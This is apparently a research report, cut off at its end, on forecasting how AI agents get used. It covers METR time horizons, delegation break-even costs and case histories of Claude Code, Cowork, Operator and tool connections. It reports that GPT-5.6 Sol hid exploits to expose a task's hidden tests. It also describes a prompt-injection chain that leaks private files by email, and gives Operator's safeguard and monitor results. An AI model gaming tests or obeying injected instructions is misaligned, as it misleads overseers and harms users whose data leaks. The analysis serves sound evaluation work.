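| The job above | $15 | $40 | 43% | 99.2% |
| Report that someone must read closely | $60 | $40 | 75% | 99.7% |
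| Payment that can't be reversed | $15 | $1,000 | 93% | 99.92% |

If errors per step halve every four months, the first job becomes worth delegating more than a year before the last.

This probably explains much of coding's early adoption as a use of agents. A programmer can often run a test suite in seconds, discard a bad attempt and start again. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, though METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that attempts often aren't independent. Quick checking also helps developers train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which works best when software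 can mark the answers.

An automatic check is useful only if the agent can't game it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A user who trusted those tests would have counted failures as successes and delegated work to the model too early.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure an "expenditure horizon", the break-even budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR let six models compete in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, spending up to $10,000 per run. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8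 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated break-even budgets for the six models ranged from zero to $3,300. On these estimates, it made sense to spend nothing on the older models and perhaps a few thousand dollars on the newer ones.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model runs.

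The growth has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and METR endorsed neither figure.

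METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the doubling time for task length is about 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, and METR also says in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

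The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the date on which a model reaches a given horizon by nearly five months.

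Doubling the time a task takes a human may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. If so, a modest gain in ability could bring tasks across that whole range within reach at about the same time. This is a better argument for sudden change than p^n alone, because it concerns many tasks crossing the threshold together.

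METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: software can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. In the break-even formula, this means checking takes almost no effort and repair takes little. The horizon measures q under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how much effort checking and repair take.

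### Forecasting when a use will open

Users who can easily check work may accept a 50% success rate, while others need 80% or more. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should indicate how much later the second group will start to delegate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that when METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The horizons for OpenAI's earlier o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Ord's constant-risk model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was less reliable on shorter tasks than its 50% horizon implied.

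Suppose that in August 2025 a company has many programming jobs of about 2 hours 17 minutes, requires 80% success, and wants to know when it can delegate them. The 80% horizon has to grow by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings. That would take until January 2027 at seven months per doubling, the pace METR had reported earlier in 2025, and until June 2026 at four months per doubling.

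The faster forecast was nearly right on the benchmark, while the slower one was off by about eight months. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows a version of the chart in which the model's 80% time horizon is four hours.

In this comparison, tdo's figures for GPT-5 use METR's original task suite, while the figure for Mythos uses a larger one. When METR (2026) introduced the larger suite, most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend changed somewhat. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to about three hours. Mythos passed that mark too, so the forecast still holds, but someone who unknowingly mixed numbers from the two suites could easily be wrong by a few months.

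Agents performed very differently on real work than METR's benchmark suggested. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is about one thirty-third of the length extrapolated from METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Even so, a company that relied on the benchmark would have started delegating much too early.

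OpenAI's figures are consistent with a threshold. If each task had the same costs as the $100 job, a user would lose about $28 per task at March's success rate and gain about $4 at October's. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. The increase might mean that more kinds of work had become worth delegating, or only that researchers ran more agents on the same work.

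Task length poorly predicts the order in which uses open. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 69% at communication tasks, 43% at building research infrastructure, and 25% at writing software for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Experts must spend time checking such work, so by the break-even formula, this work should be among the last to be delegated.

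A forecaster who combined a task's length, its type and the work needed to check the result would probably predict roughly the right order in which uses open. She could also list the jobs just beyond the current break-even point, so that a developer could add them to a use specification and test them before anyone adopts them. This method can't help with uses that need very high reliability, because the horizons at those levels are too uncertain. For GPT-5, the constant-risk model implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, implies about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and the result would be very sensitive to faulty ones.

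### Predicting how many new uses will appear

All of this works only for jobs that someone has thought of. For other jobs, a forecaster can at best know how often they will turn up.

*The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) presents a simple model in which each novelty makes others possible. Someone draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls, where each colour could stand for a kind of use. They return the ball with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in entirely new colours. The invention of the smartphone would be like drawing a colour for the first time, since it made new uses possible, such as ordering a taxi by app.

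When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as t^(ν/ρ), where t is the number of draws. When ν is larger, the number of colours grows in proportion to t, so new colours never become rarer. Tria and colleagues found similar regularities in the words of books, edits to Wikipedia, the songs people play online and the tags they attach to web pages.

Suppose that ν is half of ρ and that a developer has found 200 kinds of use in 10,000 conversations. The model predicts 2,000 kinds in the first million conversations, by which point the chance that the next conversation is of a new kind has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But the model does not identify the next colour, because its predictions would stay the same if all the colours were swapped around.

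An insurer can sell fire cover without knowing which houses will burn, because it knows roughly how many will and the policy caps each payout. For a developer, the corresponding quantities are m, the share of use that is unlisted, and r, the failure rate on that share. Because m counts every appearance of an unlisted use, it can be higher than the rate of novelty, which counts only the first. If 1% of conversations introduce a new kind of use and each new kind then comes up four more times, unlisted uses make up 5% of conversations.

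Like the Good-Turing estimate, the urn model's prediction can fail after a capability gain, because a better AI model may make many tasks feasible at once. In the urn model, this is equivalent to adding many new colours to the urn at the same time.

The break-even formula gives some information about r. People delegate a job as soon as it is worth delegating, so new uses start with high failure rates. The program with automatic tests becomes worth delegating while the agent still fails 67% of the time. If such jobs made up 5% of use, they alone would add more than three percentage points to the overall failure rate. A user who tracks her costs won't tolerate a higher failure rate for long, so her break-even point roughly limits the failures she notices and pays for, but it doesn't limit harm to anyone else. If an agent leaked a stranger's medical records once in 10,000 jobs, delegating to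 it would still be worthwhile for the user whenever its success rate was above her break-even point.

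## Coding agents, computer use and tool connections: what was foreseen

The urn model predicts how many new kinds of use will appear, but not what they will be. To find out whether anyone named particular uses beforehand, we have to compare what researchers and developers published before each release with what people did afterwards. Coding agents, computer use and tool connections are natural cases to check because they are the usual examples of capability gains leading to uses that specifications didn't cover.

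A document can be right about one aspect of a use and wrong about another. The kind of use is the task itself, such as writing a program. The form is how a person and an AI system divide the work, for example whether someone reads the code before running it. The scale is how many people take up the use and how much work they hand over. The last aspect is who the users are. A developer who had predicted in 2020 that accountants would write programs with AI would have been right about the kind of use and the users, but the prediction would have given her no reason to test an agent that edits files for an hour without supervision.

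### How hindsight distorts the record

People remember these three cases because they were surprising. Suppose 50 capability gains led to five important uses that nobody had listed. Someone who collected only the memorable cases would find a surprise in every one, although the true rate was one in ten. Case histories therefore can't show how often capability gains produce unlisted uses, or what share of total use they make up.

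Hindsight can also make developers seem to have foreseen more than they did. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* stated that models could now use "essentially any piece of software". That phrase covers any later use of a computer, but it wouldn't have helped a tester decide what to test. A fairer rule is to count a use as foreseen only if someone who read the document before release could have written a test for it.

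Even under this rule, a use missing from a launch announcement may still have been expected, because announcements are advertisements and a developer may leave out uses it doesn't want to promote.

### Coding: from completing lines to delegating jobs

Code completion was in use before GPT-3. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), included it in a table of existing uses of the model. One product, Deep TabNine, was trained on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed "code and writing auto-completion" first among the beneficial applications of language models.

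GPT-3 could also write simple programs, although OpenAI hadn't trained it to. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by training a GPT model on 159 gigabytes of Python code. They tested the resulting model, Codex, on 164 hand-written problems, each with a short description of a function and, on average, about eight automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had written down this use, the first to follow the large gain in capability, two years earlier.

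Chen and colleagues also expected uses that took longer to arrive, such as people who can't program writing descriptions and having Codex draft the code. They thought the effect on productivity might be limited, since engineers spend part of their day talking with colleagues and writing design documents. On safety, they assumed that a person would decide whether to run the model's code, and advised that "qualified operators" review it before running or trusting it. They also found that Codex struggled with descriptions of long chains of operations, so unsupervised work on long jobs would have seemed a long way off.

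The experiment in "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" included much of what a coding agent does. A version of Codex wrote 100 programs for each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed its tests in a sealed environment. This solved 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. The 33-point difference came from running the tests, with no change in the model. It is an upper limit on the gain from testing, because the same tests both selected and graded the programs. Still, a product that writes code, runs tests and tries again can capture some of that gain without a more capable model.

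A careful reader in 2021 could have inferred that such a product was coming. Chen and colleagues noted that real programming involves trying several approaches and fixing bugs, and that drawing many samples from a model imitates this. But their safety recommendations concerned a tool that makes suggestions to a person. By the rule above, they foresaw the kind of use and some of the users, but only part of the form.

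In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) set out a method for finding the technical, social, political and economic hazards of models like Codex. They acknowledged that the safety impacts "are not yet known or remain to be explored". That was candid, but admitting that some hazards may be missing doesn't put an upper limit on the harm they could do.

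Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, on February 24, 2025, about three and a half years after the Codex paper. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the agent could search and edit files, run tests and use command-line tools (programs operated by typing commands). It also says that in early testing the agent completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. A tester could have used that description to design long, unsupervised jobs. But the announcement described users and uses narrowly. It mentioned developers doing software engineering, and gave the product's goal as learning how they use Claude for coding.

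Claude Code was mostly used in short turns, much like a conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn, the time Claude works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand ran for more than about 45 minutes. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that operate by themselves for hours, so testing only typical turns would have missed the most demanding use.

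### From Claude Code to Cowork

Developers' use of Claude Code for tasks other than programming was a larger surprise. In *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had expected developers to use the agent for coding, and that they did, but "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". Anthropic gave this as its reason for building Cowork, a version of the agent for people who aren't developers, which it launched on January 12, 2026.

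Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Cowork the same architecture as Claude Code out of concern about "workslop", output so full of mistakes that correcting it takes extra time. Anthropic argued that software engineers wouldn't rely on Claude Code if its work needed constant cleanup. This explanation is also a sales argument, since a report is usually harder to check than a program.

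Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that people had used Claude Code to research holidays, make slide decks, clean up email, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plants and control an oven. VentureBeat quoted his post, and the website 4o4-ai repeated it. The list is third-hand, comes from one employee and includes no numbers.

As with AI Dungeon, whether these uses were unlisted depends on which list one consults. A specification for Claude as a chatbot would have covered holiday research, but one for Claude Code would not. The wedding photos are a harder case because a wrong command on a failing hard drive may destroy the only copy, whereas a programmer can usually undo a bad edit in seconds. A failure rate from coding tests wouldn't describe that risk, even if the agent typed the same commands.

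At least one outsider, Willison (2026), wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that he had been describing Claude Code "for a while" as a general agent disguised as a developer tool. He reasoned that it can help with anything a person can do by running code or typing commands, which covers almost any task on a computer. A tester who asked what Claude Code could access, instead of what developers would want from it, might have come to the same conclusion before release.

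The new uses grew fast. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were managers, salespeople and lawyers. Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention these groups, although Chen and colleagues had anticipated users who can't program.

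Being wrong about who would use Claude Code mattered less than one might expect. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs ended in a verified success, such as passing tests or saving finished work to the project, compared with 29% for everyone else. Under a looser standard that counts partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. If Anthropic had tested Claude Code only with programmers, its estimate of the success rate would have been off by a few points but still useful.

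Users' knowledge of the particular task made a bigger difference than their profession. Sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A specification would therefore have been more informative if it had described users by their knowledge of the task rather than by profession. A model assigned these ratings by reading transcripts, and Anthropic could not observe whether the finished work was useful outside the session. The ratings also don't capture harm to people who weren't involved.

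By the time it launched Cowork, Anthropic had stopped trying to list the uses in advance. It said it was releasing the product early because "we want to learn what people use it for", and encouraged customers to try things they didn't expect to work. It described the agent's permissions instead. Users choose which folders and outside services Claude can see, and Claude asks before taking significant actions. Claude can still delete files if instructed to or if it misinterprets an instruction.

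On January 12, Anthropic released Cowork to a small group, the subscribers on its $100 and $200 plans. It added subscribers on the $20 plan on January 16, and teams and businesses on January 23. The small first release should have given Anthropic a chance to learn what people did with Cowork before it reached everyone. Four days is enough time to find bugs and common requests, but too short to discover uses that people only attempt once they trust an agent.

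### Computer use: familiar tasks and familiar risks

Researchers were building agents that operate web pages by 2017, seven years before Anthropic released computer use on October 22, 2024. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, was also available before the release. People generally complete 70% to 75% of its tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% working from screenshots, about twice as many as the next-best system, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

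Claude's ability to use computers surprised Anthropic more than the uses of that ability did. The company had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the skill carried over to other programs faster than the company expected. Demonstrations also went wrong unexpectedly. In one, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

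Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) suggested computer use for automating repetitive processes, building and testing software, and open-ended tasks such as research. One example was filling in a form with data from the user's computer and the web. Replit, whose software builds apps, was already using the feature to check apps while they were being built. Other early customers were using it for tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

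In the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, the entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* lists under intended uses only Anthropic's description of a model moving a cursor, clicking and typing, which describes the capability rather than its uses. The entry understates what was available, because Anthropic did name uses elsewhere, but one of these, "open-ended tasks like research", would not have told a tester much more.

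Testers could have made a better list. Anthropic described computer use as mainly a way for AI systems to apply the skills they already had, rather than increase them. If so, a tester could have started from the tasks people already brought to Claude in chat and asked what would happen if Claude carried out the last step itself. For example, someone who asks for help with a complaint to an airline may also want Claude to submit it, and someone who asks which shoes to buy may want Claude to buy them.

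OpenAI took roughly this approach with Operator, a web-browsing agent it released three months later. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

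OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm important actions cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction is the same for serious mistakes, their rate would fall from five in 100 prompts to one in 200. The original rate comes from only 100 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The estimate also applies only if users ask for the kinds of tasks OpenAI guessed they would.

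The card reports how well several other safeguards worked, each on a set of tests that OpenAI compiled. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

| Safeguard | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before risky actions | 607 tasks in 20 categories | Asked in 92% of cases where it should have |
| Refusal of high-stakes tasks, such as banking | Artificial examples | Refused 94% |
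| Training against prompt injection | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | Fooled by 23%, down from 62% |
| Separate monitor for prompt injection | 77 attacks based on testers' attempts | Caught 99% |

None of these figures estimates performance on attacks that nobody had yet invented. OpenAI reports that after testers discovered new attacks in one session, it raised the share of attacks that the monitor catches from 79% to 99% in a single day. This suggests that the monitor can miss a sizeable share of attacks when new ones appear. A developer who knows about them can sometimes improve the monitor quickly, but it remains vulnerable to attacks that are kept secret.

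People foresaw the general risk of prompt injection. Anthropic named it in October 2024, and in early January 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that worries about it had delayed Operator. On the day of Operator's release, Willison predicted that people would find "all kinds of novel successful prompt injection style attacks". A year later, Anthropic still warned Cowork's users about prompt injection and added that the risks weren't new with Cowork. The category of risk stayed the same for 15 months, though no one could have listed the individual attacks in advance.

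Anthropic also named spam, misinformation and fraud as risks in October 2024, and it focused particularly on the US election, which was two weeks away. It monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. These measures cover actions that could serve many schemes, so they don't depend on predicting a particular one.

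Operator's form and model both changed within months. On May 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model, and kept the same layered approach to safety. In July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which it advertised for tasks ranging from buying ingredients for a dinner party to building a financial model. OpenAI had tested Operator on shopping but warned that it struggled with complex tasks and with slideshow and calendar programs. A financial model needs to be more accurate than a grocery order, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

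By 2026, computer use had become one component of broader agents. Cowork, for example, can work in a browser if the user adds Claude in Chrome. AI developers had foreseen the kinds of use and the main risks well. Anthropic had also been right about users, starting with software developers and expecting the feature to become easier for people with less experience. But developers couldn't specify the form the feature would take, because the ability to click and type became part of products that could do many other things.

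### Tool connections: what no single specification covered

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot call services run by other companies. In June it added function calling, in which a programmer describes the functions in her own software, the model returns the name of a function and the values to give it, and her software carries out the call. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that lets any compatible application use any compatible tool.

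All of these made it easier to connect tools, but none was a capability gain. The models' ability to use tools well improved separately. A month before MCP appeared, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the best models, and it scored 46.0% on the airline tasks in TAU-bench, which tests agents that use tools. Its predecessor had scored 36.0%. Some combinations of tools that MCP made possible in 2024 would have become useful only with later models, even if the standard itself never changed.

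Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files, another that opens web pages and a third that sends email. A tester who tries each tool separately finds that the agent sometimes misreads a file, trusts a malicious web page or emails the wrong address. With only the browser, the agent has nothing private to give away. When it has all three tools, instructions on a malicious page can lead the agent to find a private file and email it to a stranger, a leak that none of the separate tests could have produced.

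Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since ten tools form 120 groups of three and 20 tools form 1,140. A tester can instead sort tools by what they allow. If the relevant properties are whether an agent can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out, there are only eight combinations, however many tools exist, and only the one with all three properties allows this particular leak. Someone could write that specification before release, but only if they had thought of the right properties. Checking these three would not reveal, for example, that an agent controlling an oven can cause a fire.

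A safeguard that works for one route to a service may also fail for another. Operator has a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive websites, such as email, if the user stops paying attention. But an agent connected to a mailbox through a tool never opens the website, so watch mode can't pause it. Applying the failure rate from Operator's tests to this agent would assume a protection it doesn't have.

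Early in 2026, users began assembling such systems for themselves. The best known was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, connect to a model and to their own accounts, and instruct through messaging apps. Many of the tasks were familiar, since OpenAI had tested Operator on purchases and email a year earlier. The difference was that one agent could have standing access to several accounts and keep working while its owner was away. Users chose the model, tools and permissions themselves and had no reason to write a use specification. The model's developer had written one, but for a system without those connections.

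Developers have trouble detecting such combinations even after the fact. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. It had to judge each call in isolation because it couldn't reliably tell which calls belonged to the same session. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. But at 40 calls per session, roughly typical for Claude Code, as many as 32% of sessions could include an irreversible call. The per-session figure is closer to what someone deploying an agent needs to know.

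The calls included uses that an announcement about tool use would be unlikely to mention, such as retrieving patients' medical records, moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories, responding to fires and trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic can't tell how many of these were simulations, and suspects that many of the riskiest were tests. OpenAI had foreseen trading agents well enough to explicitly forbid people to use Operator for automated stock trading and other investment decisions, though the cryptocurrency trades ran on a different company's models.

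For tool connections, the individual tasks were mostly foreseeable, but the users were less so. The scale of use is hard to judge because no developer can observe all the agents that people run at home. The main omission was that each specification described a single tool, product or model, while the most important risks came from combining them.

### A forecast that missed

Code completion came into use much as forecasters had described, but far fewer people used ChatGPT Agent than OpenAI had expected. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents would join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Information reports that OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. Use peaked at four million people around the agent's launch in July. That was 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying users, but only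 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users. Within a few months, fewer than one million people were using it, and OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

According to The Information's source, people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that operates a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. ChatGPT's subscribers mostly didn't use the agent despite its wide range of possible uses, which counts against the premise that users find new uses after release. Claude Code's users did find new uses, but they were mostly programmers who already knew how much one can do with typed commands.

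Forecasting a use that never becomes common does little to weaken a guarantee about a system's failure rate. Suppose an evaluator expects one use to make up 10% of the total and it makes up 0.6%. If the other uses grow in proportion, each one's share becomes about 1.10 times as large, so the overall failure rate can rise by at most about a tenth, for example from a measured 0.0100% to 0.0110%. If instead an unlisted use makes up 0.6%, and the system could fail on all of it, the limit is about 0.61%, more than 50 times higher. An evaluator should therefore include doubtful uses on her list, since a wrong guess mainly wastes the time spent testing it.

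OpenAI's forecast may have been more early than wrong. The Next Web (2026) reports that Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, had roughly eight million weekly users by mid-July 2026, and that more than a million of them used it for work outside software development. These figures are OpenAI's own and unaudited, and they don't show how much of that work people delegated. But they suggest that the use of agents for general office work did start to spread, about a year after ChatGPT Agent launched and through a product that OpenAI had built for programmers. A forecaster in 2025 could therefore have predicted this kind of use and still tested the wrong product for it.

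## How far the mix of uses has moved, from usage records

Usage records can show how much of total use changes in a year, which a few well-known launches can't, provided someone sorts the conversations the same way each time. OpenAI and Anthropic each use a language model to label large samples of their users' conversations, and publish the share of each label. The shares have moved by amounts that a careful evaluator could have allowed for. The number of unlisted uses that appeared is much harder to measure, because a fixed set of labels has no category for them.

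### A year of ChatGPT messages

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and drew one message from each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled the messages without any person reading them. It read each message along with up to ten earlier ones and assigned one of 24 labels, such as translation or recipes, which the researchers then grouped into seven topics.

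| Topic | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | −7 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | +5 |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | 7% | 11% | +4 |

The last row combines two topics, and its shares are 100% minus the other five. Writing and technical help lost a combined 19 points and other topics gained 19, so the total variation distance between the two years is about 0.19. If one of the combined topics shrank while the other grew, the true figure could be as high as 0.26, ignoring rounding. Sampling error is too small to explain these changes, because a month's sample contains roughly 85,000 messages and the margin of error on a 24% share is therefore about 0.3 points.

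For a guarantee about rare failures, the largest growth factor matters more than the distance. Multimedia grew most, by a factor of about 3.5. If the failure rate within each topic stayed the same, the overall failure rate could have risen to at most about 3.5 times its old value, which is within the fivefold growth allowed in the earlier worked example.

The number of failures depends on how many messages people send as well as on those rates. People sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Technical help's share of messages fell by more than half, but the number of such messages still rose from about 54 million a day to about 131 million. Even if no failure rate changed, each kind of failure in technical help would have happened more than twice as often.

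The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues found that little of this increase came from ChatGPT attracting more casual users. People who had signed up by the middle of 2024 also changed their habits, and their share of non-work messages rose almost exactly as fast as the overall share.

Long-standing users also sent more messages over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to better models and to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities", but they don't estimate how much each contributed. The second cause supports the premise that people find uses after release. It also means the mix can keep changing when no model has improved, so an evaluator can't wait for the next capability gain to recheck her list.

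### What the categories hide

The distance of 0.19 depends as much on how topics are categorized as on how people's use changed. Merging two categories adds their changes together, so if one grew while the other shrank, the changes offset each other. Merging can therefore reduce the measured distance but never increase it.

The ChatGPT data show how large this effect can be. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up 79% of messages in mid-2024 and 77% a year later. Anyone who treated them as a single category, "help with words and facts", would have concluded that use had hardly changed, although a tenth of all messages had moved from one part of that category to another. Other ways of sorting messages from roughly the same year give other answers:

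| How the messages are sorted | Distance over the year |
|---|---|
| The three largest topics against everything else | 0.02 |
| Asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing something | 0.11 |
| Topics, with the two smallest merged | 0.19 |
| Work or not work | 0.20 |

The second row comes from a separate label for what the user wanted. In July 2024, requests for information and requests for tasks each made up about 46% of messages. A year later, requests for information had risen to 51.6% and requests for tasks had fallen to 34.6%. The remaining 13.8% of messages expressed a view or a feeling.

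Merging uses into broad topics also hides the fastest growth. Suppose that the 2% for multimedia in 2024 was 1.9% for analysing images and 0.1% for creating them, and that by 2025 these shares had grown to 3% and 4%. Image creation would have grown by a factor of 40, while the whole category grew by a factor of 3.5. These shares are invented, but the same thing can happen inside any broad topic. A new use that nobody had tested could even replace an older use within the same topic without changing the published shares.

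A topic's share of use can stay the same while the harm from failures within it changes, because OpenAI didn't design its topics to group uses by how likely or serious failures are. Practical guidance includes tutoring, repairs, names for a podcast, and health. If questions about medicines doubled and requests for podcast names fell by the same amount, practical guidance would stay at 29% while the harm from wrong answers went up.

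The labels also aren't a good way to measure the share of unlisted use. The model that sorts ChatGPT messages can choose "other" when someone requests a capability that isn't on the list, but according to its instructions this "should be pretty rare". A classifier with that instruction will tend to put unfamiliar requests into familiar categories. The published topic also combines "other" with unclear messages and questions about ChatGPT itself. Its share could therefore be higher or lower than the share of unlisted use.

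A longer list of categories would capture more detail, but people find it harder to apply. Chatterji and colleagues asked human labellers to sort messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 on whether a message concerned work, 0.46 on its topic, and 0.34 on which of 332 work activities it belonged to. On topics, the model's agreement with the most common human answer was 0.56.

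Labelling errors can understate change as well as exaggerate it. If the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both years, the measured distance between the two mixes shrinks, much as it does when categories are merged. For example, if it assigned a fifth of messages at random, with the same odds each year, a true distance of 0.24 would be measured as 0.19. Chatterji and colleagues used one model and one set of instructions for the whole period, which makes it more plausible that the errors were consistent. But errors could also create a false trend if people began to phrase the same requests differently.

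Long lists have the opposite problem when samples are small, because chance alone makes two samples differ. If use were spread evenly over 3,000 tasks and never changed, two samples of 100,000 conversations would still be about 0.10 apart on average. The same samples sorted into seven topics would be less than 0.01 apart. An evaluator should split one period's conversations randomly into halves, measure the distance between them, and treat that distance as no change.

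### The second year

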